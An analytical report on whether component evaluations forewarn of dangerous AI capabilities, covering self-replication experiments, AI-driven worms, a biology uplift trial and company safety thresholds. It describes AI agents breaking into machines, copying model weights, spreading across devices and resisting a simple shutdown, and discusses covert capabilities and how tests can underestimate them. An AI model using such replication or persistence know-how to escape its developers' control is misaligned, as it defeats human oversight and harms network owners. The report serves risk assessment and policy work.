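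A low success rate is therefore less reassuring for replication than for an attack that gets only one chance. Persistence also affects copying itself, rather than being only a stage that follows it, because it determines how many attempts each copy gets. Palisade measured the success rate, p, but not the number of attempts, k.

They also supplied the targets. Each machine had the expensive graphics processors (GPUs) needed to run a model, one flaw that was easy to exploit, and no defences. Its application stored login details that would get an intruder into the machine itself, and the prompt included the machine's address. Air and colleagues think the main bottleneck for replication outside the laboratory is probably finding machines on the internet that have suitable processors and that current open-weight models can break into.

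### Spreading through a network

Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026), in *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, came closer to testing whether copies would multiply. A worm is a program that spreads from one computer to the next by itself. Theirs used an open-weight model that fits on one GPU to work out a separate attack for each machine. They released it 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines, all with common security flaws they had planted, and left it alone for seven days each time.

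On average, the worm identified 31.3 flaws, took over 23.1 machines and copied itself to 20.4 of them, or about 88%. Most of its failures came before the copying step. Copies made further copies for about five generations on average. On machines too weak to run the model, the worm installed only the rest of its software, which sent queries to a copy of the model on a GPU it had taken over elsewhere in the network.

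Guan and colleagues argue that earlier evaluations, including RepliBench, underestimated small models. They think these models can reason well enough to attack a network but lack technical knowledge, so they built a scaffold that supplies relevant hacking guidance at each stage and keeps track of what the agent has found. If they are right, some failures in component tests came from weak elicitation. But their scaffold also does part of the work an unaided agent would have to do, so the result is better evidence about a worm that people build than about a model that escapes by itself.

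The researchers' network was more varied than Palisade's targets, but every machine on it still had a way in. They also chose not to give the worm tools for hiding. The worm survived for a week, but this is a weak test of persistence because they had built the environment for it to spread in.

### Copying onto cheap devices

Most home computers can't run a large model, which would limit how far a worm like this could spread. In *AI models may be capable of self-replicating without access to a datacenter*, Zhou and Freeman (2026), who both work at Anthropic, asked whether small models could run on poorly secured household devices instead.

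The study combines several experiments, each covering a different part of the problem. In one, a model with 9 billion parameters got a language model running on 8 of 9 types of hardware. In another, Zhou and Freeman connected 15 Android TV boxes and ran a 26-billion-parameter model across them. The boxes cost about $55 each, according to Stanciuc (2026) in *Anthropic says small AI models may soon copy themselves onto smart devices*. The model produced 0.39 tokens per second, so a paragraph of a hundred tokens would take more than four minutes. The researchers themselves had divided the model among the boxes, according to 量子位's *Claude团队又搞事* (2026), a Chinese report on the study.

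The experiment closest to full replication used eight cloud machines that imitated Android devices. An agent had to find the machines, get a model running on them and keep spreading. GLM-5.2, the Chinese model that had stalled partway through AISI's simulated company network, reached all eight machines in four of five trials and seven in the other. No other open-weight model in the test completed the cycle. With only five trials, GLM-5.2's true rate of reaching all eight could be anywhere from about 28% to more than 99%.

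Zhou and Freeman found a composition gap in self-replication, the operation that worries evaluators most. Models with up to 30 billion parameters could do many of the steps but made mistakes when combining them. Zhou and Freeman predicted that the gap would close by the end of 2026, when small models should match GLM-5.2 if they keep improving at their past rate. The Dispute Index's *Anthropic's self-replicating AI warning and its critics* (2026) notes that the two researchers call this a rough estimate.

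The study also found that earlier work can make later steps easier. When one generation passed its debugging notes to the next, the success rate for getting a model running rose from 45% to as much as 84%, according to 量子位. A component test that starts each agent from a clean state would miss this advantage. Most effects of chaining seen so far make agents do worse, but a replicating system could get better at a step by repeating it.

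### The critics' case

Gregory Kurtzer, who founded the Rocky Linux operating system, objected that Anthropic's experiments involved no self-replication, hacking or agency, and that the researchers had set up the experiments to succeed. The Dispute Index reports similar objections from the AI researcher Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Brandon Vigliarolo of The Register, a technology news site.

The objection about hacking is correct, because the imitation devices had an open port that required no login, so the agent didn't have to break in. Reuters' *AI Models May Soon Self-Replicate Without Access To Data Centers, Anthropic Warns* (2026) also mentions that the tests left out some security steps. Zhou and Freeman acknowledge this and describe the result as an upper bound on real-world success.

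Kurtzer is also largely right that GLM-5.2 did not replicate itself. It spread a different model, with 8 billion parameters, while running on a separate server because it was too large for the devices. Switching off that server would presumably have stopped the spread. Models in the smaller model's size class still make mistakes when chaining the steps, so the copies could not be expected to carry on alone. The test showed that a capable model can direct the whole process, and the TV boxes showed that weak hardware can run a fairly small model. No experiment in the study had a model running on such devices direct its own spread.

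Lack of agency is a weaker objection if the question is what models can do. Researchers told the agents to replicate in all these studies, but a person with bad intentions could do the same. The objection matters more if the concern is that a model will replicate against its developers' wishes. Air and colleagues report that AISI has seen no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations, although its measure of the ability rose from 5% to 60% between 2023 and 2025.

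The other open-weight models failed in the same set-up, so the claim that it guaranteed success goes too far. Zhou and Freeman also state the main limitation: "We don't yet have a full rogue replicator" (quoted in Saxton, 2026, *A language model on the computer that runs my lights*).

Even a full replicator on such devices might be slow and fairly easy to notice. Stanciuc reports that each copy would probably take a day or more. Kimwolf, a real botnet that infected over two million devices, would have had about as much computing power as 40 high-end GPUs. Internet providers could look for large file transfers between household devices that don't normally communicate.

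### What each demonstration left out

The table compares the demonstrations with RepliBench's four abilities.

| Demonstration | Obtaining weights | Obtaining resources | Installing a copy | Persisting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Own weights, in an open folder | Used a password from the prompt | Yes, the whole system | One separate run against a simple shutdown |
| Air and colleagues, Qwen models | Own weights, unguarded | Broke into named machines with one easy flaw each | Yes, and copies made further copies | Not tested |
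| Air and colleagues, Claude and GPT models | Qwen's weights, unguarded | Broke into a named machine with one easy flaw | Yes, but a copy of Qwen | Not tested |
| Guan and colleagues | Own weights, unguarded | Broke into machines with planted flaws | Yes, with the model itself only on machines with GPUs | Ran for seven days without trying to hide |
| Zhou and Freeman, GLM-5.2 | A smaller model's weights | Used devices that required no login | Yes, but GLM-5.2 stayed on its own server | Not among the steps tested |

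All five demonstrations cover installing a copy. None required an agent to get weights past a developer's security, pass an identity check, or keep lasting control against people trying to remove the copy. AISI had found models weakest on these tasks. The demonstrations therefore show that some of the difficult tasks can be avoided, but they don't show that RepliBench's results were wrong.

An agent that steals computing power doesn't need a bank account, so failing an identity check is poor evidence that it can't replicate. An open-weight model doesn't need to steal its weights either. In some of Palisade's runs, the agent chose without prompting to download Qwen's weights from a public website instead of copying them from its own machine. For a model like this, two of RepliBench's obstacles largely disappear. They remain for a model such as GPT-6.2 Astra, which broke through AISI's hardened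 network in every completed run but whose weights OpenAI has not released.

The necessary abilities are thus split between current models. The models that are best at hacking would have to steal their own weights first, while the models that anyone can download are worse at hacking. Testing a single model on every component reflects this split accurately, but the results could become out of date as soon as someone releases the weights of a stronger model. A strong model could also spread a weaker one, as Opus 4.6 and GLM-5.2 did, but the copies would be only as capable as the weaker model.

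Persistence has no comparable way around it. The existing demonstrations give almost no evidence about this ability when defenders are active.

### Where the operation begins and ends

If full replication means that a model copies itself to a machine it can already use, the Fudan researchers demonstrated it in December 2024. AISI published its component tests, RepliBench, four months later, too late to give any warning of it.

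In May 2026, about 13 months after RepliBench, Palisade gave the first full demonstration of replication in which the agent also has to break into the machine and its copy has to be able to do the same. Much of that gap may be a delay in testing rather than useful lead time. Opus 4 came out in May 2025, a month after RepliBench, and completed Palisade's pipeline twice in 36 runs when researchers later tested it. Those two successes meet the standard for breaking in and installing a model, but not for a model copying itself. A government watching only published demonstrations would have learned of this ability about a year after a model that had it went on sale. By then, Anthropic and OpenAI had removed replication from the thresholds that trigger their main safeguards.

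Under the strictest definition of full replication, the model would have to take its own guarded weights, find usable machines on the open internet and keep its copies running while people try to remove them. None of these studies demonstrates that, so if the RepliBench results were a warning, at least 19 months have passed without it happening. The same component scores were therefore too late, about a year early or not yet confirmed, depending on which steps count as part of full replication.

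## Do models' scores on biology subtasks predict what people achieve in a laboratory?

In biology, a person does the physical work and the model advises them, whereas in network intrusion and self-replication the AI agent carries out the operation itself. Success in biology therefore also depends on things a written test of the model doesn't measure: how well the person handles samples, what equipment they have, whether they notice when something looks wrong and whether they know what to ask.

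Some people would also have succeeded without the model. Uplift is the gain in people's success from having a model, usually compared with having only the internet. A model can answer a question perfectly and still provide no uplift, either because a good video already answers it or because the person can't put the answer into practice.

### Models beat experts on written tests

AISI tests models on troubleshooting questions, which describe a problem in an experiment and ask for advice. Human experts scored 44% on the biology questions. By late 2025, the best models scored a little over 80%, and every leading model that AISI tested beat the experts. Models also overtook experts in mid-2025 on questions that include photographs from the laboratory.

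AISI also asks models to write protocols, the step-by-step instructions for an experiment, and grades them out of ten. A score below five means that something essential is missing. Models began to write feasible protocols in late 2024, and AISI confirmed some of them in a laboratory. Models also help non-experts write protocols for recovering a virus. Their odds of producing a feasible one were 4.7 times as high with a model as with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). If 10% of the internet group had succeeded, for example, that ratio would mean 34% with a model. This result shows uplift in writing a plan, not in carrying it out.

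The gain on other computer-based work is similar. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) describes a study of eight sets of tasks in which novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet.

Some newer tests come closer to measuring the judgement that laboratory work requires. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) took 20 decisions from real laboratory records, gave agents the evidence available at the time and asked them to choose the next step. GPT-6 Astra met 40.8% of the grading criteria and Claude Opus 5.5 met 40.5%. The agents interpreted past experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. They did better with a one-sentence hint, which suggests that they had the necessary knowledge. A novice wouldn't know which hint to give, though an expert might give it without thinking. The benchmark is small and comes from a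 startup, Gamow Labs. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* (November 2026) introduces 100 tasks based on raw experimental data, because images selected for scientific papers may be less ambiguous than everyday results.

### A trial with 153 novices

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman et al., 2026) reports the largest published test of whether such scores carry over to physical work. The researchers ran it in the summer of 2025 with 153 people who had little or no laboratory experience, randomly divided into two groups. One group of 76 could use the internet but no language models. The other 77 could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with safety classifiers switched off. Everyone had four hours of training in using models before the researchers assigned the groups. Participants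 then had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in an equipped laboratory, with goals but no instructions. The people who assessed their samples didn't know which group each sample came from.

The five tasks used harmless materials and together represented the skills needed to build a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA (molecular cloning) and producing a harmless virus. The main outcome was the share of people who completed all three.

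Four of the 77 people with models succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The result is therefore compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter of its value without them, or raising it to more than two and a half times that value.

The models may have helped with cell culture, which 68.8% of people with models completed, compared with 55.3% of those without. The difference was not quite statistically significant among all participants (P = 0.059). It was significant among those who attended at least 35 sessions, and people with models also succeeded about six days earlier. None of the other tasks showed a significant difference.

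People with models also got further through the tasks. Hong and colleagues tracked 22 steps, and the group with models was ahead at all but the last step of cloning. These comparisons aren't independent, because anyone who reaches a late step has also passed the earlier ones. But a statistical analysis that allowed for the order of steps also favoured the group with models on each task. An evaluator who had measured only progress through the steps would have expected the main outcome to improve too, but the trial did not find that improvement.

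The core sequence was itself closer to a set of component tests than to a whole operation. Participants didn't have to find materials or set up a laboratory. They also received the DNA for the virus task ready-made, so nobody had to use the product of one task in the next. Hong and colleagues warn that success in the trial doesn't show that someone could complete a real project alone.

### What forecasters expected

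To decide how many people to recruit, Hong and colleagues had to predict what share would complete three tasks from the success rate on each one. From pilot simulations, they estimated that 58% of people with models would succeed at cell culture, 85.5% at cloning and 63% at virus production. They combined these rates, assuming that people who succeeded at cell culture were more likely to succeed at virus production, and expected 40.4% to complete all three tasks.

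In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 77 people to predict the result: 17 virologists, 30 biosecurity experts and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions).

| Forecast or result | Completed core tasks, internet only | Completed core tasks, with models |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers' pilot simulations | 18.8% | 40.4% |
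| Median virologist | 30% | 40% |
| Median of all forecasters | 12% | 27% |
| Median superforecaster | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

Every group expected models to help and overestimated how well novices would do without them. The virologists, who knew the most about the work, were furthest off, though there were only 17 of them. The researchers may have combined the rates soundly, but the rates for cloning and virus production were far too high.

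### How this fits with AISI's laboratory studies

AISI gives a more positive account of its own internal studies, reporting that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks when given access to an LLM" (in a wet lab, people handle physical samples). The UK government put the finding more strongly, saying that models help non-experts succeed at laboratory work that "would previously have been out of reach".

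AISI's statement is compatible with the trial. More than two thirds of the people with models completed the cell culture task, which experts had expected to be hard for beginners, and Hong and colleagues could have written AISI's sentence from that result alone. But more than half of the people without models also completed the task, so most of the successes can't be credited to the models. The government's wording is a claim about what would have happened without the model, which only a comparison group can support. AISI's published summary includes neither a comparison group nor the number of participants for these studies.

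AISI also found that novices who interacted more with the model were more likely to succeed. The model may have helped them, or determined people may both ask more questions and do better work. Hong and colleagues found no significant relationship of this kind in cell culture, but their estimate was too uncertain to rule one out.

The two sets of studies may also have different results because their tasks differ. A model can raise the success rate on one hard task without much effect on the share of people who complete three tasks. AISI said in December 2025 that it aimed to release more of its laboratory results, but none of the posts listed on its blog in late November 2026 presented them.

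### Why strong models gave so little help

The models participants could use included OpenAI's o3, which had outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to a METR post by Luca Righetti (2026), who co-authored the trial. Four things might explain the gap between that score and the trial's result.

The trial may have had too few participants to detect a real effect. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting an effect if models doubled the odds of success. But the small sample can't explain the absence of an effect as large as forecasters expected. If 27% of people with models could complete the tasks, a group of 77 would produce four or fewer successes about once in a million trials. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?*, a summary by the nonprofit that ran the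 trial, similarly concludes that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

Novices may also have been poor at getting help from the models. Experts write benchmark questions in technical language and include the relevant details, which a novice may leave out. A novice may also not recognise a wrong answer. In the trial, 40% of the people with models never uploaded an image, although a photograph is an obvious way to ask why a sample looks wrong. If this were the main problem, people who used the models more should have done better, and they didn't clearly do so. However, Hong and colleagues could check this only for cell culture, where novices needed the least help. The number of prompts is also a poor measure of their quality.

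A third possibility is that people were limited by tacit skill, which is learned by watching and practising. Both groups named YouTube as the most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Over time, people with models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without them became more convinced that models would have helped. Hall reports a similar pattern among working scientists in *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*. They use AI a great deal but get less help from it in the laboratory.

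But tacit skill doesn't explain which tasks people failed. Most people managed cell culture, which depends heavily on sterile technique and a trained eye, but people did badly at cloning, which begins with choices they can make entirely on a computer.

*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) examined those choices using participants' notebooks and conversations with the models. In the original analysis, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right materials for cloning, but only 12 completed the task, so the main obstacle seemed to be physical skill. The notebooks showed that many of the 56 had also requested wrong materials, and then used those. In their final attempt, only 29 people had a plan that could have worked. The 12 who succeeded were 41% of those 29, compared with 21% of the 56 who had requested the right materials.

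Novices failed at both planning and physical work. Of the 60 people who requested any materials, 31 had an unworkable plan, and 17 of the remaining 29 failed at the bench. The models contributed to the planning failures because they often gave incorrect advice. A component test of the right skill could have detected this. AISI's plasmid-design test, which models struggled to complete, is much closer to what the novices needed than troubleshooting questions are.

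### What newer models might change

The fourth explanation is that the models were not good enough yet. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle poorly written prompts much better than mid-2025 models did. Novices using 2026 models may therefore have less trouble eliciting useful answers, and the advice they get may contain fewer errors.

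No published trial has repeated the experiment with 2026 models. The review mentioned earlier reports that current models can accurately guide a user through recovering a live virus, but that doesn't show how many novices could follow the guidance.

By a rough calculation, better planning advice alone might have raised the share of people who completed the whole core to 11%, compared with 6.6% for people using only the internet. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a workable plan and 41% of them had succeeded, about 25 would have completed the cloning task instead of 12. A third of the 12 also completed the other core tasks, and at the same rate about eight of the 77 would have completed the whole core. This estimate may be too high, because the people who found a workable plan were probably more able than the rest, or too low, because better models could also help with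 the other tasks and with physical technique. A repeat trial of the same size would probably be too small to detect an improvement from 6.6% to 11%.

After learning the 2025 results, Parry and colleagues' forecasters expected even less. Their median forecast for people with models was a 7% success rate in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030. They made these predictions before the reanalysis showed how many failures began with a bad plan. If models raised the success rate from 5% to 25%, the median forecaster would put the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 at 0.7% instead of 0.3%.

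People who already have some training may gain more than novices, because they can ask more precise questions and catch more errors. The null result therefore can't rule out dangerous uplift for a biology graduate. Experts would be harder to recruit for a trial, and success at novel research is harder to define.

Trials are also slow. Four leading models came out while this one was under way, and its results appeared six months after it ended. Righetti proposes running such trials about every six months to check the faster written tests, and says the cost needn't be prohibitive (this one cost $1.9 million). If a trial found more uplift than expected, a company could tighten the safeguards on a model it had already released. Righetti acknowledges that this doesn't work for releases that can't be reversed, such as a model whose weights anyone can download.

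## How do existing company and government rules treat partial evidence?

AI companies release new models much faster than anyone can run laboratory trials like the one with 153 novices, so they have to judge a model's danger from quicker, less complete tests. Their safety policies list capabilities, called thresholds, that trigger stronger safeguards. None of the main policies requires a full demonstration of the harmful operation, and companies have made some important decisions only because their tests could no longer rule out a capability.

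### How much evidence is enough?

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in effect since 8 July, has four thresholds. Two cover biological and chemical weapons. A model reaches the lower one if it could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons that could cause a catastrophe, and the higher one if it could replace the rare experts needed to develop new weapons of this kind. The third threshold covers AI systems with enough access and skill to commit sabotage with catastrophic consequences, and the fourth covers AI that can automate or dramatically speed up research.

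Anthropic hasn't fixed a test for any of these thresholds, because it can't yet specify in advance which evaluations will show whether a system has met them. The standard of proof also varies. For sabotage, it is enough that a system could plausibly carry it out. A forecast can meet the AI research threshold, because it is enough for Anthropic to "observe or expect" progress at twice the earlier rate, provided that automation is plausibly a substantial cause.

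OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two capability levels. OpenAI must sufficiently reduce the risks of a model that reaches "High" before releasing it, and a model that reaches "Critical" also needs safeguards during development. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can either find unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them without human help, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack from start to finish given only a goal. The first ability covers only part of an intrusion, so a model can reach OpenAI's highest level without carrying out a complete one.

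In a comparison by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, other companies' thresholds also differ in whether they describe a component task or an end-to-end capability.

| Company | What the model has to make possible | Piece or whole? |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | A moderately skilled person finds valuable new flaws and automates attacks on them | Piece |
| Meta, "Cyber 1" | Automated break-in, from start to finish, to a company-sized network that follows best security practice | Whole |
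| Meta, "Cyber 2" | Automated discovery and exploitation of critical flaws in popular, secure software before defenders can fix them | Piece |
| OpenAI, "Critical" | Either of the two routes above | Either |

The Forum lists the amount of evidence needed to show that a model has crossed a threshold among the questions that remain open.

Under the September 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, Google DeepMind runs early-warning tests with an alert level that a model should reach before it becomes dangerous enough to need the full safeguards. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the alert level for cyberattacks in 2025. Google DeepMind judged that the model had not reached the dangerous level, but responded to the alert by testing more often and speeding up its work on safeguards.

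Developers that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) also define their own risk levels, but they have to add a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation and for improvements after testing. They commit to going ahead with a model only if its risks are still acceptable with that margin included, so greater uncertainty makes that standard harder to meet. Signing is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act is binding and lets the European Commission order a company to withdraw a model.

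The United States has only proposals at the federal level. Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) describes three major ones from members of Congress. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put the burden of proof on developers, who would need approval before releasing an advanced model. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act would set no binding federal safety standards. The SAFE AI Act, still a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies and let the government require limits on how fast capabilities grow.

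### The argument from inability

A safety case is a structured, evidence-based argument about a system's risks. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) recommends such documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues, but describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The simplest safety case is that a model can't carry out a harmful operation because it fails at a required part of it. Each of this argument's three premises has failed in practice.

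The decomposition has to be complete, meaning there is no way around the component the model fails. RepliBench's identity check didn't meet this condition, because agents could break into computers instead of renting them. A human accomplice could also pass the check and leave the rest to the model, so the argument covers only a model that acts alone.

Elicitation has to be strong enough that failure shows a lack of ability. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted in its policy changelog that some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques, such as letting the model reason step by step or taking the best of several answers, though it thought the risk of substantially underestimating its models was low (Anthropic, 2026). Even a token limit can make a model look less capable than it is. GPT-5.5 could solve the long hacking task only after AISI removed the limit.

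Tests also need a margin for progress, so that a model that passes as safe still lacks the dangerous capability at the next test. Anthropic's first policy set this margin in effective compute, which combines the computing power used in training with improvements in training methods. Tests were supposed to give warning while a model was still a factor of six short of the dangerous capability, and Anthropic repeated them whenever effective compute had grown fourfold. A model that passed as safe at an effective compute of C should then have stayed safe up to 6C, and the next test would come at 4C.

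Anthropic later acknowledged that it had not designed its evaluations in one domain to establish this margin, and that existing techniques couldn't predict one with confidence. It dropped the figure in October 2024. Capabilities can also jump between tests. GPT-5.1 failed every time it attempted Palisade's replication task, and GPT-5.4, released four months later, succeeded in a third of the runs where it cooperated. Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months, long enough for a jump of that size, but it must publish an extra analysis if it releases a significantly more capable model between reports.

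Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) bases its case on misaligned models partly on inability, claiming that they are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It combines this with claims about how models behave and how well Anthropic's precautions would limit any harm. Its listed limitations include that models may have stronger covert capabilities than Anthropic believes (the elicitation problem) and that their capabilities may change suddenly with scale (the margin problem).

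The argument had already become harder to make for AI research. In February 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in force, but warned that confidently ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required more subjective judgement than it would like. It published a separate report on sabotage risk so that it wouldn't have to rely only on those judgements.

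### Anthropic's decisions on biology

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter safeguards, known as ASL-3, without having established that the model needed them. The safeguards included filters against dangerous requests and stronger protection against theft of the weights. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* at the time allowed release with ordinary safeguards only if a model was "sufficiently far away" from the thresholds. Anthropic had shown this for its earlier models, but it could not clearly rule out that Opus 4 had reached the biology threshold.

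In one of Anthropic's tests, people wrote plans for acquiring biological weapons. Those who used Opus 4 scored about 2.5 times as high as those who had only the internet. The test measured planning, and nobody had shown that a novice could build a weapon with the model's help.

The later trial with 153 novices had a null result, so the decision may have been a false alarm about complete beginners. Anthropic's own threshold concerns people with some technical training, and the trial doesn't show whether the decision was a false alarm for them. A false alarm would have meant extra filtering and security for a model that still went on sale, so Anthropic risked little by acting on a test of one component task.

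Eight days before the release, Anthropic had also made its ASL-3 security standard easier to meet by no longer requiring protection against sophisticated insiders, such as employees capable of stealing a model. It argued that the biology risk came mainly from large numbers of users getting past the filters.

Anthropic had earlier been unable to rule out that its models met the lower threshold, but by September 2026 it had concluded that one did. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 says the model could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background to synthesise a known weapon. It places the model below the higher threshold, but "with some uncertainty".

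Anthropic reached the same verdict on the higher threshold for Mythos 5.2 in November. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes some of the evidence in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026). In one exercise, experts used the model on difficult scientific problems, including one on bacteriophages (viruses that infect bacteria). Graders estimated that reproducing the experts' reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 days for reports written with the earlier Opus 5.5. Of the 16 people who worked on the bacteriophage problem, 13 thought they couldn't have finished in the 16 hours available without the model. The model was saving experts more work on component tasks, but the complete plans were still poor, and no report has yet scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility.

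Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 was probably below the higher threshold, but objects that Anthropic hasn't said clearly what result would have put it above. He expects that someone will eventually find a way around the models' weaknesses, and he isn't convinced that these tests would reveal the resulting jump in capability in advance. The sudden jump in results on AISI's Zero Energy range gives some support to this doubt. But scores on Irregular's multi-step hacking tests rose more gradually, so a biology test with a similar spread of difficulty might give more warning than an overall judgement that a model is still below the threshold.

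### OpenAI's "Critical" rating

OpenAI also acted on results it called preliminary. Its *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August, after a few days of internal tests, that the company could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI immediately paused any internal work with Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements.

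OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gave the company little guidance on what to do. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique from April 2025, points out that the framework contained no details of the capability tests and did not yet specify how OpenAI would respond to a Critical rating.

OpenAI confirmed the rating on 1 September, after further tests. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* says the rating means that the model can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. This is the first of the two routes to Critical, so OpenAI's explanation relies on part of an intrusion rather than a complete attack.

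On 1 December, AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra had completed Zero Energy, which is independent evidence closer to the second route. AISI considers that the results support the Critical rating for both models. The results don't prove that the models meet OpenAI's full description of the second route, because nobody was defending the simulated network. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had rated only High, failed on the same network, and this contrast gives OpenAI's ratings some further support. OpenAI had begun to act nearly four months before this demonstration became public.

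### A threshold met by forecast

Anthropic has gone further, stating in a securities filing of 10 November that it has met its threshold for AI research (quoted in Zinner, 2026, *Derived from Lagging Indicators*). It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expects from future models, "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, states that this model does not meet the threshold, though Anthropic is uncertain about that too. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, because the system card is about a single model and the filing is about where the company's research is heading.

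Outside reviewers thought Anthropic might have been late. METR, which had extensive access to the company's private data, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low. But it found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Mowshowitz also disagreed with the verdict on Mythos 5.2, citing METR's estimate that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9, and possibly as much as three.

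The dispute is partly about what the threshold means. Anthropic clarified in April 2026 that it meant a doubling in the rate at which AI improves, not a doubling of researchers' productivity. Under wording revised again in July, the threshold would not be met if other factors held the overall rate of progress steady, even if AI made progress dramatically faster than it would otherwise have been. Anthropic acknowledges that the threshold has been hard to define in practice. People who accept the same measurements can therefore still disagree about whether a company has crossed it.

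It is also unclear how much the November finding requires Anthropic to do. The policy requires outside review when a heavily redacted risk report covers a model that crosses the research threshold. A finding based on future models doesn't clearly meet that condition.

### Self-replication is no longer a threshold

Live in the Future's *AI Self-Replication Jumped from 6% to 81% in One Year* accuses both companies of relaxing their rules on self-replication as their models got better at it. The policy texts confirm that the rules changed, but the main changes came before the improvement the article describes.

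Anthropic's original policy made autonomous replication a trigger for stronger safeguards. According to the change log in its current policy, the company replaced this trigger in October 2024 with a "checkpoint", which would lead only to more testing and faster preparation of safeguards. Seven months later it released Opus 4, the model with the 6% success rate. Anthropic explained that it had chosen replication partly to have some threshold while it worked out what the real threats were. It had since concluded that replication at the levels it first considered didn't call for ASL-3 safeguards. Version 3.4 of the policy contains neither the threshold nor the checkpoint.

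OpenAI's April 2025 update, *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, lists autonomous replication among the areas for which the company was still developing threat models and capability tests. The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities* similarly describes these as areas that companies understand poorly or can't yet test well enough.

Anthropic's reason was that the abilities it had been testing for were less dangerous than it had assumed, while OpenAI's was that the risk needed more study. OpenAI's reason fits the later demonstrations, which still use different definitions of where replication begins and ends. But without a threshold for self-replication, even a complete demonstration wouldn't automatically lead to stronger safeguards, unless the model also crossed a threshold for something else, such as hacking. The EU Code still includes self-replication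 among the capabilities that developers have to consider.

### What the rules trigger, and what it costs

These findings mostly lead to safeguards, more review or a later release. OpenAI's response to Astra was one of the most expensive so far. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models intended for release. The largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold at publication. OpenAI also estimated that its new monitoring used about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitored. OpenAI was responding both to the Critical rating and to its models' break-in at Hugging Face.

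Anthropic's precautions have different drawbacks. The filters on its public models block some harmless requests as well as dangerous ones. On 30 November 2026, it also paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, as Eadicicco reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (2026). Holding back a release delays revenue, but it doesn't by itself stop a company from training or studying the model.

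According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level. Anthropic dropped the unconditional form of this promise in February 2026, arguing that if careful developers stopped alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace of development. It still promises to delay a highly capable model until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. But this promise applies only while Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model, or if it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument about its own.

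A halt across countries would keep careful companies from falling behind, because their competitors would have to stop too. But a false alarm would do far more harm, because it would stop every frontier developer, including those whose models were nowhere near the threshold, and governments would have to check that other countries had stopped. Dario Amodei, whose company has acted on partial evidence several times, still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. He prefers legislation that would limit the speed of development.

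A company can also reverse its findings more easily than a group of states can. If further tests in August had shown that Astra was below the Critical level, OpenAI could have lifted the extra restrictions on its own, having lost a few weeks and some computing power. States that had halted training together would first have to agree that the finding was wrong.

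## Should partial demonstrations be enough for an international halt finding?

A joint halt would be costly and hard to reverse, so states have good reason to demand strong evidence before ordering one. But if they wait until a model has carried out the whole harmful operation, the warning may come too late. They need to estimate how likely the model is to be capable of the whole operation, and how much harm would result from halting unnecessarily or too late.

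### The probability at which a halt is justified

Let p be the probability that the capability is present, F the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss. Halting is a mistake only if the capability is absent, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × F. Carrying on has an expected cost of p × M. Halting is the better choice when

p > F / (F + M)

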